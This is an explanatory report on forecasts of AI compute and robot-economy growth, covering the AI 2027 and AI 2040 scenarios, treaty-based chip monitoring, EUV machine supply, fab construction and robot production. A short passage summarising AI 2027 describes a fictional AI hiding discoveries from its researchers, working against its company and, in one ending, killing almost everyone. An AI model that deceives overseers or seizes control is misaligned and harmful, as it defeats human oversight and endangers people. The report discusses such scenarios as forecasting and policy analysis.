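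Davidson and Hadshar make a similar argument from history. Societies have spent only a small part of their income on raw materials for centuries, so skeptics should explain why shortages would limit growth now. A commenter answered that the economy has grown by four or five orders of magnitude in the past 10,000 years. This record makes a shortage during the next tenfold growth surprising, but it is weak evidence about the next thousandfold. The 18 doublings in the worked example amount to growth of more than five orders of magnitude, as much as in those 10,000 years.

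Progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. The forecasts mostly use rough calculations for these limits, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI has called for more research on them. On current evidence, the Earth's energy supply could support doubling in a few months at ordinary learning rates, but weekly doubling would need unusually fast learning, far more efficient machines or industry in space.

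Compute has more room to grow than industry as a whole, because AI data centers account for only tens of gigawatts of the world's 18 terawatts of energy use. Davidson and colleagues therefore allow for about 17 doublings in chip production. The first nine or so could come from giving AI a larger share of existing energy. After that, compute could grow faster than the power plants and fabs that support it only if chips became more efficient.

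## What do published scenarios say about compute in the 2030s?

Forecasts of when robots would start doubling come mostly from scenarios, which are year-by-year accounts of how AI might develop. In the fastest scenario, a robot economy starts doubling yearly in 2028, while in slower ones this doesn't happen until the mid or late 2030s. Most of their figures are for robots or world output, so readers have to infer how fast compute would grow. The scenarios also cover what governments would allow, which the previous section's estimates of how fast robots could double leave out.

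### A robot economy by the end of 2028

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings that share the same events until October 2027. By then a fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI system for its research and has evidence that the system is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending.

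In the race ending, AI far more capable than any person is managing much of the economy by mid-2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the governments waive most regulations. People do the building at first, following instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, about the rate at which American plants build cars today.

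At that point a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year. The zones grow faster because they can buy supplies and old equipment from the human economy. The term sY in Binder's equation represents the same effect, which shrinks as the robot economy outgrows its suppliers.

In this scenario, the zones are full by late 2029, so governments open more around the world. By early 2030, robots and factories also occupy large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By 2035, its machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun and covered the Earth with data centers and laboratories.

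These events don't fit a doubling time of one year. In the roughly 14 months between the end of 2028 and early 2030, yearly doubling would raise production from 1 million robots a month to 2.2 million, far too few to fill much of the ocean. If filling it took a thousandfold expansion, the robot economy would have to double every six weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues think robots might eventually double in a few weeks, as some plants and insects do, if raw materials last. They also describe economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32-fold, over a few years. Since the world economy now doubles about every 20 years, that implies a doubling time of seven to eight months. The ending seems to require the fastest of these rates almost immediately.

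None of these figures is a doubling time for compute. The scenario's compute forecast, by Dean, ends in December 2027 with a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents. If compute then doubled yearly along with the robot economy, the stock would reach 400 million by the end of 2029. If human workers kept building the fabs and yearly additions grew 1.7x, as Dean's figures imply for the years after 2027, it would reach about 375 million. A robot economy that doubles yearly would therefore make little difference to compute in the 2020s. It would make a larger difference later if it kept doubling yearly after human-built supply could no longer grow that fast.

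AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to 2026 than afterwards. It says AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. At the slow end, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031, and the robot economy would start in 2032. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AI to match people at intellectual work, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

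### The slowdown ending doesn't slow industry

In the other ending, OpenBrain at first keeps the suspect system running but stops its copies from communicating freely. Researchers then find that it has been hiding discoveries from them, so OpenBrain shuts it down and trains new systems whose reasoning people can follow. This slows OpenBrain down. To protect its lead, the US government closes the AI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain's compute grows 2.5-fold almost at once, with no new chips. The amount of compute the world adds each year now takes a year to grow that much.

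In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, industry speeds up as much as in the race ending, and a little sooner. The United States and China announce their special economic zones in February 2028, and OpenBrain starts buying car factories. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of American car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain's planners expect a million a month by mid-2028, counting autonomous vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids. This tenfold increase comes largely from converting existing plants, as the United States did in the Second World War, so it doesn't show how quickly robots can build new ones.

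The slowdown affects chips more than robots. In July 2028 the two countries agree on a treaty, and from August they convert their fabs to make chips that can run only AI systems that comply with it. Both sides then replace their old chips, which takes several months. On Dean's figures it would take longer. If additions grew 1.7x, the fabs would make about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, as much as the total stock at the end of 2027. Replacing that stock would take a year's production, so the world's compute wouldn't grow during that year.

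### A deal that delays superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario of what it thinks should happen instead. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people in every field. Companies in the scenario build superintelligence in 2040, rather than in 2030 as they would have without the deal.

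The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is primarily a recommendation. Its authors don't expect governments to carry out the plan, but they regard the effects they describe as predictions of what would happen if governments did. The growth figures for the 2030s are therefore conditional forecasts, and they can't be tested against what happens in the 2030s if the two countries never sign such a deal.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Few companies design or make AI chips, so the governments could order all of them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They would also trace existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan,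 not a forecast*, calls this a compute treaty rather than a set of voluntary promises by laboratories.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If compute kept growing at its present rate, the world would have about 360 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, and the 1.5% they missed would amount to more than 5 million, over three times the capacity of today's largest data center. But the hidden chips would matter less each year if the monitored stock kept growing, falling to about 0.05% of the total after five yearly doublings.

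Under such a system, governments choose a rate of compute growth below what the fabs could support. Alexander gives several reasons for not choosing zero. Arms control agreements tend to break down within a few decades, so the two countries should use the time while they have it. A hidden project with 1.5% of the compute might set off its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make it steadily easier to train dangerous AI on a few machines, which no inspector could find.

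The schedule therefore depends largely on diplomacy between the two countries. In the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities as fast as they consider safe. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use millions to billions of AI systems at that level for safety work and everything else. Around 2040, once they are very confident that AI systems share human aims, they let development continue to superintelligence.

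### How fast the economy and compute grow under Plan A

Even in this slowdown, the economy would grow faster than it ever has. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, it would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect world output to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. They think it would grow even more without the severe limits that governments agree to place on AI progress and robot production.

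A 200-fold increase is between seven and eight doublings, or one every 16 months on average. Doubling every year would give a thousandfold increase over the decade, so the fastest growth can last for only part of it. AI compute is currently doubling faster than this average. Despite the political limits, the 16-month average falls between Binder's two estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated industry, which are about a year if people consume nothing and 20 months if they consume half of output.

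The scenario covers its compute path in a supplement, *Compute in Plan A*. The summaries mostly describe output and income, but one income figure gives a hint about compute. As AI takes over office work, the American government starts paying every citizen a dividend, which it ties to compute because prices of most other goods are falling extremely fast. Alexander writes that the dividend rises with compute production, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for deflation.

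That is a 64-fold increase in two years, or a doubling every four months. If the dividend grew exactly as fast as compute production, fabs would be increasing their output eightfold each year, compared with about 2.5-fold today. This would be the fastest compute growth in any of these scenarios, despite a treaty meant to slow AI down. But citizens might also be receiving a growing share of the new compute, and the adjustment for deflation might account for part of the rise, so four months is more of a lower limit on the doubling time than an estimate.

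The figure is also hard to reconcile with an economy that doubles yearly. Such an economy grows fourfold over two years, so compute production would grow 16 times as much as everything else. That can happen while compute is a small part of the economy, as it is today, but it can't continue for long because the new fabs and power plants would soon take up most of what industry could build.

Alexander also explains why the governments limit growth outside the data centers. If the American economy grew 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, the American economy would become nine times larger relative to the Chinese one after ten years, and China would have a strong reason to abandon the deal before that happened. The two countries therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor. In these zones, a shortage of permitted land would limit a robot industry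 long before a shortage of sunlight did.

### Choosing whether to limit chips or algorithms

Plan A allows much more compute because it aims to slow algorithmic progress instead. In an online discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project author said that AI progress is safer when it comes mostly from more chips. The two countries can count chips, and each can threaten to destroy the other's if the deal fails, but nobody can take back an algorithm once people know it. Plan A therefore requires companies to publish their research, partly because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals can use immediately.

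Some readers wanted the opposite, with governments heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve. One guessed that in many cases this would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. An author called the idea one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Another reader doubted that officials could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would have to judge hundreds of technical disputes while companies exploited every gap in the rules. Governments know how to control physical objects such as fabs and lithography machines.

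The same reader suggested going further and dismantling the supply chain. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the leading fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for making them, and would break up the teams that know how to build them. The reader estimated that rebuilding all this would take 10 to 20 years, even if the agreement collapsed and everyone started racing again.

If the stock of compute wears out at a rate of 30% a year, as in Epoch AI's GATE model, and nobody makes replacements, it halves every 2.3 years and about 5% is left after ten years. An author of Plan A replied that letting compute shrink this way might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about cheating. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage in a world full of data centers, but might give a large one if almost none were left.

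Governments that start with the same fabs in 2029 could see compute double several times a year or disappear, depending on the policy they choose. The engineering estimates in the previous section apply only if governments permit growth close to the maximum. This condition is easy to overlook because governments have so far restricted where AI chips go much more than how many chips companies make.

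### Would investors, suppliers and robots keep up?

Growth also requires more than permission to build. A reader commenting on the announcement of Plan A argued that the plan's growth figures depend on three linked assumptions: that investment in AI does not collapse, that shortages of chips and power do not delay construction for long, and that robots become capable enough to do the physical work.

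One author objected to the idea that growth in the scenario must be free of bottlenecks. The author replied that growth does face bottlenecks, but that, as the group understands them, they "don't bite hard enough" to prevent the scenario's growth rates. The author added that the assumptions about robots and AI research are linked, because companies close to fully automating their research are probably also close to having robots that can reliably build and run power plants, fabs and mines.

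Correlation between the three assumptions affects the odds. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, all three would hold only 34% of the time. If they always held or failed together, the chance would be 70%. But a strong correlation also means that one failure would bring others. If AI research turned out to be hard to automate, robots would probably arrive later, investors would earn less, and suppliers would cancel new factories. Much also depends on what "close to" means. AI could design a good robot within weeks, but a mine or a fab would still take years to build before robots could run it.

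Skeptics base part of their case on the size of current investment. A commenter noted that the largest cloud companies spent $148 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue in May was equivalent to only about $12.5 billion a quarter. The commenter also cited a projection by Epoch AI that the cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their cash flow by the third quarter. Comparing their spending with Anthropic's revenue exaggerates the gap, since Anthropic is only one of their customers, but it does show how much the build-out depends on income that investors expect and companies haven't yet earned.

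The deal itself could frighten investors. Plan A begins with a temporary halt to AI development, and one reader expected this to cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as if governments dismantled the whole supply chain. Investors wouldn't know whether the halt would end or what pace governments would allow afterwards. Another participant thought the loss would be smaller. Interest rates are low enough that investors value income ten years away at more than half as much as income today, and Plan A allows plenty of growth in the meantime.

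This argument assumes that investors believe the governments' promises. A fab takes four to five years to build, so its owners would have to trust that the growth rate permitted in 2034 would justify an order placed in 2030. If they didn't, compute would grow more slowly than the treaty allowed.

### Amodei's proposals

The nearest equivalent from the head of a leading AI company is much milder. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

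Such a wait would slow the software feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new model would take about three months once AI does the research, so adding two or three months would make each cycle 1.7 to 2 times as long. The wait wouldn't limit the number of chips. With a doubling time of nine months, the world's compute would grow by 17–26% in those two or three months.

The rule would therefore have its largest effect just as an intelligence explosion was starting, and little effect before that. It would not slow the industrial explosion, since robot factories could keep copying themselves whether or not the next model was ready. The power to block training could affect compute more, because companies buy many of their chips to train new models and would order fewer if they expected the government to stop them.

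### Later starts and a ceiling

Other scenarios have robots taking over industry later. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a robot-run industry matches human industry between 2034 and 2039 and then doubles every year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) *AI 2027* gives the same doubling time for 2028, so the two scenarios differ mainly in their dates. If robots match human industry in 2034, their output grows 64-fold by 2040, compared with only twofold if they match it in 2039.

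The number of robots at the start is as important as the date. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a recorded conversation, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman argue that people should already expect a "wild" future based on current trends, and they discuss what would happen with 100,000 self-improving robots. If that number doubled every year, it would take more than 13 years to reach a billion. *AI 2027* describes an industry that makes a million robots a month. If that industry had been doubling yearly, it would have about 17 million robots and would reach a billion in six more years. Converting car factories first therefore saves over seven years, as long as the robots are good enough to be worth making in such numbers.

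Sevilla and Edelman also considered whether AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, within five years. It was proved with AI in November 2026. Forecasters who expected slow progress in mathematics were wrong, but the proof is weak evidence that robot production will start early, because proving a theorem doesn't require factories.

The country with the most robots may not have the most compute. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China is five times ahead in energy, talent and robots between 2028 and 2030 but five times behind in capital and compute. Its lithography is 15 years behind but advancing twice as fast as ASML's did historically. At that rate, China would reach ASML's present level in seven and a half years, and would catch up in 15 if ASML kept to its old pace. Chinese robots could quickly build fabs and power plants in the meantime, but the fabs would still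 contain older machines. Compute can double as fast as robots only if the robots and the best chipmaking tools are in the same supply chain.

Compute could also stop growing, as it does by 2045 in the production scenarios in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. This can happen even if fabs keep making the same amount of compute every year. If 30% of the stock wears out annually, the stock settles at a little over three years' production, at which point new chips only replace old ones. Compute could therefore go a long time without doubling even with an enormous chip industry and very fast growth in the early 2030s.

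The table lists the growth rates. The averages and the halving time follow from the scenarios' figures and the assumptions described above.

| Scenario | What doubles | Doubling time | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Robot economy | About a year, less with trade, perhaps weeks later | From the end of 2028 | Superintelligent AI directs industry and raw materials last |
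| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Robot economy | About a year | From mid-2028 | AI stays under human control, and industry faces few regulations |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | World output | 16 months on average, about a year at times | 2030s | The United States and China agree in 2029 to limit AI and robots |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Dividend tied to compute | 4 months | 2033 to 2035 | Shows growth in compute only if payments track its production |
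| Dismantled supply chain | Stock of AI chips | Halves every 2.3 years | After a deal | Governments destroy the fabs, and 30% of chips wear out each year |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Robot-run industry | 1 year | After 2034 to 2039 | Robot industry has first matched human industry |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | Compute | No further doubling | By 2045 | Compute levels off |

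## How much could robots speed up chip production?

Doubling the number of robots wouldn't necessarily double chip production. Leading fabs already run with few people on the floor, so robots could add little there. Most of the labor robots could replace is in construction and in the factories that make chipmaking tools.

| Stage | Time today | Work that people still do | What stays slow even with robots |
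|---|---|---|---|
| Building a fab | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States, with permits and design | Nearly all the construction | Permits, and about a month for concrete to reach full strength |
| Making an EUV machine | 12–18 months from order to delivery | Making mirrors and light sources, final assembly | Testing and calibration |
| Installing tools and qualifying the line | Up to a year | Connecting and tuning the tools | Runs of test wafers |
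| Processing a wafer | 12 weeks on average, 14–20 for advanced chips | Repairs and maintenance | More than 1,000 steps in sequence |
| Raising yield on a new process | 1–2 years | Finding the causes of defects | Runs of test wafers |
| Packaging, assembly and testing | About 6 weeks | Setting up lines, repairs, some assembly | Testing |

### Inside the fab

Machines already move wafers between tools and perform each step, while technicians mostly maintain and repair the equipment. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* attributes about 35% of the cost of making chips to equipment, 25% to materials, and 10–15% each to utilities and construction. That leaves 10–20% for maintenance and labor. Even if labor inside the fab were free, costs would fall by at most 20%, and the tools wouldn't run any faster.

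Processing a wafer takes about 2,000 steps, according to Intel's Chris Auth, who leads development of the company's current manufacturing processes and was interviewed for Dwarkesh Patel's *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (2026). If a wafer spends 16 weeks in the fab, it averages one step every 80 minutes, including the time it waits for a free tool. Better scheduling could shorten the wait. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which AI raised equipment throughput by 3–5% in selected uses.

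Wang also explains why much larger gains in software may hardly affect a fab. A lithography machine prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil, and computers must first calculate the mask's shape. Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys made some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster. But chipmakers calculate the masks once for each design and then use them for every wafer. If the calculation takes two weeks and processing the wafers takes 16, a 50-fold faster calculation means the first wafers are ready after about 16 weeks instead of 18. Later wafers take as long as before, and the fab still produces the same number each month.

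Catching design errors could save more time. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects worked on the first attempt. A failed design has to go back through months of manufacturing, so AI that found more errors beforehand could bring new chips to market much sooner. It would also free some capacity by wasting fewer test wafers, but it would not add any chipmaking tools.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is harder to raise by thinking alone. According to Auth, Intel's instruments inspect wafers between steps, and electrical tests at the end find more failures. Engineers then cut through a defect, examine it under an electron microscope and work out which layers caused it. A change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and some defects appear only when a fab runs at high volume.

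AI could analyze the results of a run almost immediately, but the next full run would still take 14–20 weeks, so only about three consecutive runs fit into a year. Fabs can test many changes at once, and some experiments need only part of the process. AI would therefore help most by choosing better experiments. A company that copies a mature process skips most of this experimentation, although it still has to show that the new line gives the same results.

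### Building the fab

Robots would have much more to do in construction. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab can hold 2,000 tools with an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections each. Workers therefore have to make about 100,000 connections. Robots could make them around the clock, and factories could build larger sections of the fab in advance.

The difference in fab construction times between countries shows how much time better organization could save, even without robots. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the longer American schedule to permits and to crews that don't work day and night. According to TrendForce, TSMC has reportedly cut its American construction time from about three years to between one and a half and two as it gained experience. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* describes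 the extensive reviews that American projects need before construction starts, which robots can't shorten.

GATE bases its construction time on 635 fabs, which took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from groundbreaking to production, according to TrendForce.

Cheaper construction would not make fabs much cheaper, because equipment accounts for over 80% of their capital cost, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. Most tools take only hours or days to install and tune, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US* reports that getting the first group of tools to work together takes months. Qualification follows and can bring the total to a year.

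The need for construction labor may also peak too early for robots to help. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a shortage of cleanrooms (the dust-free halls that house chipmaking tools) to limit chip production in 2026 and 2027. He expects EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

### The supply of EUV machines

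ASML (2026) says it can make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring the yearly totals to about 85 and 110. In October, ASML warned that even these increases would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It is now looking for ways to expand further in 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

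Dylan Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. If they had 275, ASML's plans would bring the total to about 535 by the end of 2028, which is growth of 25% a year, or a doubling time of just over three years.

Dylan Patel also calculates how many EUV machines are needed to make AI chips. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can complete about 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips each year takes about three and a half machines.

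At that ratio, 535 machines could support about 150 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if none of them made chips for phones or PCs. If compute kept growing 2.5x a year, AI would need around 200 gigawatts of new capacity in 2029. Unless the machines became more productive, the shortage would begin by 2029 even if AI companies outbid everyone else.

Dwarkesh Patel reports a similar limit from Intel's chief technology officer, who said that Intel could only double its leading-edge wafer production with today's global stock of chipmaking tools. AI compute now doubles every nine months. Intel makes only a small share of the most advanced wafers, so doubling its output would fall far short of doubling the world's total.

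A small number of robots could in principle replace the workers who limit ASML's expansion. An EUV machine has about 18 curved mirrors, each with many extremely thin layers of metal, so building 65 machines a year takes around 1,200 mirrors. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German company Carl Zeiss work on them. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

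More robots would help only if they could do this specialized work. If AI learned to make the mirrors as well as Zeiss's staff, the company could copy that skill to any number of robots, whereas each new human specialist needs years of training. The supply of EUV machines therefore depends more on when robots can first do this work than on how quickly their number doubles.

### Would AGI speed up growth by only 20–30%?

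An engineer who develops AI for a semiconductor fab estimates that leading-edge wafer capacity would grow about 17–18% a year over the next two to three years if artificial general intelligence (AGI) and capable humanoid robots were available immediately. The estimate defines AGI as AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Capacity would otherwise grow 14% a year, according to an industry projection. Growth would therefore be 20–30% faster, but the doubling time would fall only from 5.3 years to between 4.1 and 4.5.

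Much of the argument is that fabs are already automated, EUV machines take over a year to deliver, and raising yield requires real wafers. The engineer also thinks the shortage of technicians is easy to solve without robots, since entry-level training takes 8–10 weeks and a full qualification takes two years. Humanoid robots might make expensive mistakes, such as fitting the wrong one of two similar seals, so fabs would test them for months before relying on them. The engineer calls the final figure a guess.

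The figure already looks too low. ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV machines by 25% a year with human workers, well above the 17–18% that the engineer expects with AGI and robots. Wafer capacity may grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer processes need more EUV passes per wafer. But each machine is also getting faster. TSMC plans to expand its 2-nanometer and closely related capacity by 70% a year through 2028, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026). That rate isn't comparable with the engineer's baseline, which covers all leading-edge lines, because a new process starts from almost nothing.

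The reasoning behind the estimate is more convincing than the estimate itself, at least for the first two or three years. Any fab that opens in that period is already under construction, and its tools will come from existing factories. The estimate is less useful for the 2030s, when toolmakers could have built new factories. The engineer would reconsider if ASML raised its output from 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. ASML's present plans would achieve about a third of that increase.

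### Latency and throughput

Chip output can double every month even if each wafer takes three months to make, because the time one wafer takes (latency) is separate from the number of wafers finished each month (throughput). Suppose fabs start 100,000 wafers in January, 200,000 in February and 400,000 in March. They will finish 100,000 in April, 200,000 in May and 400,000 in June.

The difficulty is building enough production lines. By April, when the first 100,000 wafers are ready, the fabs need the capacity to start eight times as many. Fabs can't produce more fabs themselves, so the whole system that builds and equips them has to grow, including construction robots, mirror makers, tool factories and their suppliers.

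Delays limit its growth in the same way as they do for robot factories. If the system builds the equivalent of itself a times a year, and each addition opens after a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ).

Fabs have taken 22 months on average from groundbreaking to production. For illustration, robots might cut this to ten months, with six for construction and four for installing and qualifying tools. The last column assumes a two-month delay, which would require a very different way of making chips.

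| System builds its own equivalent | Doubling time with a 22-month delay | With a 10-month delay | With a 2-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 19 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Twice a year | 13 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Ten times a year | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |

With a ten-month delay, the system would have to build its own equivalent twice a year to match today's nine-month doubling of compute through new lines alone. A further fivefold increase in its productivity would only shorten the doubling time to about four months. No cell in the table reaches monthly doubling, because at that pace most of the system would always be under construction. The time needed to build production lines, rather than the three-month wafer cycle, therefore sets a practical floor on the doubling time.

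Today's toolmakers are far from these rates. If performance per unit of chip area grows 1.3x a year and AI can't take any more wafers from other customers, wafer production must grow 1.9x a year for compute to grow 2.5x. If there are 535 EUV machines at the end of 2028, ASML would have to deliver about 490 more in 2029, up from perhaps 110 in 2028. Faster machines would lower that number, but deliveries would still have to rise steeply.

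### Ways around the tool shortage

One way to make more chips is to get more output from existing machines. EUV machines already run about 90% of the time, so eliminating all downtime would raise their output by only 11%. Exposing wafers faster could raise it more. Dylan Patel expects the light source's power to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts, which could let a machine process up to twice as many wafers if the rest of the fab kept pace. Chipmakers are already paying for such improvements. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading machines rose by a third between the first and third quarters of 2026, to €3.29 billion.

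Chipmakers could also use older processes, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Dylan Patel. Older lithography machines can print 7-nanometer chips without EUV, and fabs might have roughly as much 7-nanometer capacity as 3-nanometer. If each 7-nanometer wafer provided half as much compute as a 3-nanometer wafer, AI companies could get 50% more compute.

Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but he expects older chips to be further behind newer ones in practice than in peak speed. Large models run across many chips, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but only about one terabyte a second between chips. Older chips each have less computing power, so more data has to cross these slower links.

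Patel notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper chips, although TSMC makes both with closely related processes. This also supports using older fabs, because if most of the gain came from better design and networking, engineers could apply some of it to new 7-nanometer chips.

Redesigned memory could save even more EUV capacity. Dylan Patel calculates that memory accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2 million passes per gigawatt. Manufacturers hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, so that each pass yields many more bits. If memory needed almost no EUV capacity, the same machines could support about 1.7 times as many AI chips. But memory makers would have to replace much of their other equipment.

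Taking wafers from phones and PCs could raise AI's share of wafers at most eightfold from its 2025 level. Dylan Patel thinks AI can take little more capacity from them on the newest production lines, but he expects more memory production to shift to AI. High memory prices could cut smartphone sales from 1.1 billion a year to between 500 and 600 million in 2027.

Multiplying the most optimistic figures gives 2 × 1.5 × 1.7 × 8, or about 41 times as much compute. The real total would be lower, because the gains overlap and AI's share has risen since 2025. A 41-fold increase is just over five doublings. Compute could double every nine months for four years before using up that increase, which would give robots time to learn how to build tool factories. If compute doubled every month, the increase would be used up in less than six months.

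After that, toolmakers would have to build many factories in parallel, and they have a strong financial reason to try. The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data center and its chips. Tripling the price of the machines would raise the total by only 5%, even if the machines lasted just one year. Suppliers have been cautious because earlier booms ended badly, but they respond to demand. In early 2026 Dylan Patel expected ASML to make just over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, and ASML may now reach that level in 2028.

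Parallel factories would raise throughput, but the first new one would still take time to build and equip. A simpler replacement for EUV would help more. Some companies are developing particle accelerators as light sources, but these are large and complicated too. Dylan Patel thinks a replacement that is both simple and easy to mass-produce is very unlikely by 2030.

### When transistors stop shrinking

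Faster chip factories would also have to make up for slower improvement in the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when graphics chips will stop improving because engineers can't make transistors any smaller. It found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the improvement in speed among 1,948 chips released between 2006 and 2021. It then extended both trends to their physical limits.

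In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops rising in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. An H100 already performs about 7 × 10¹³, so the lower end of that range would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

This limit is probably too pessimistic for AI chips. The model leaves out the circuits that do most AI calculations, as well as chips with several layers of transistors. Epoch AI cites another analysis in which transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on whether such stacking works. If performance rose with density at 1.3x a year, those gains would last 11 to 18 years. AI researchers might reach the limit sooner, since 20- to 100-fold is only about four to seven doublings.

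Stacking also uses more manufacturing capacity. Two layers of circuits can double the performance per unit of finished chip area, but the fab has to print both. If tools are scarce, performance per pass through a lithography machine is the better measure, and stacking improves that much less.

The effect on compute growth depends on how fast chip area grows. The table compares doubling times for the compute added each year, with and without the recent 1.3x annual gain in performance per area.

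| Growth in chip area for AI | Doubling time with the 1.3x gain | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x a year | 17 months | 37 months |
| Doubles every year | 8.7 months | 12 months |
| Doubles every three months | 2.7 months | 3 months |

The limit on shrinking transistors would slow compute growth most if robots arrived late. If the chip area produced grew only 1.25x a year, as Dean expects after 2027, compute's doubling time would more than double once transistors stopped shrinking. If robots and toolmakers could double chip area every year, compute would still double yearly.

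## How close are robots to what the forecasts assume?

Forecasters who expect industry to double every year or faster assume that robots can build and run mines, power plants, fabs and robot factories with little human help. They also assume there will be a great many robots. In Binder's model, one robot body replaces about four full-time workers, so replacing 3.5 billion workers would take almost 900 million robots. In *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In late 2026 the world makes a little over 5,000 humanoids a month, and most of them do little useful work. Production and ability need separate evidence, because either can improve without the other.

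### How many robots the world makes

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the production of five types of robot. They assumed that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, without help from robots or superintelligent AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
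| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time across all types of robot is about three years. Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because it is easier to double from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider quadrupeds a better guide. Customers use quadrupeds for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers sell the cheapest for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges.

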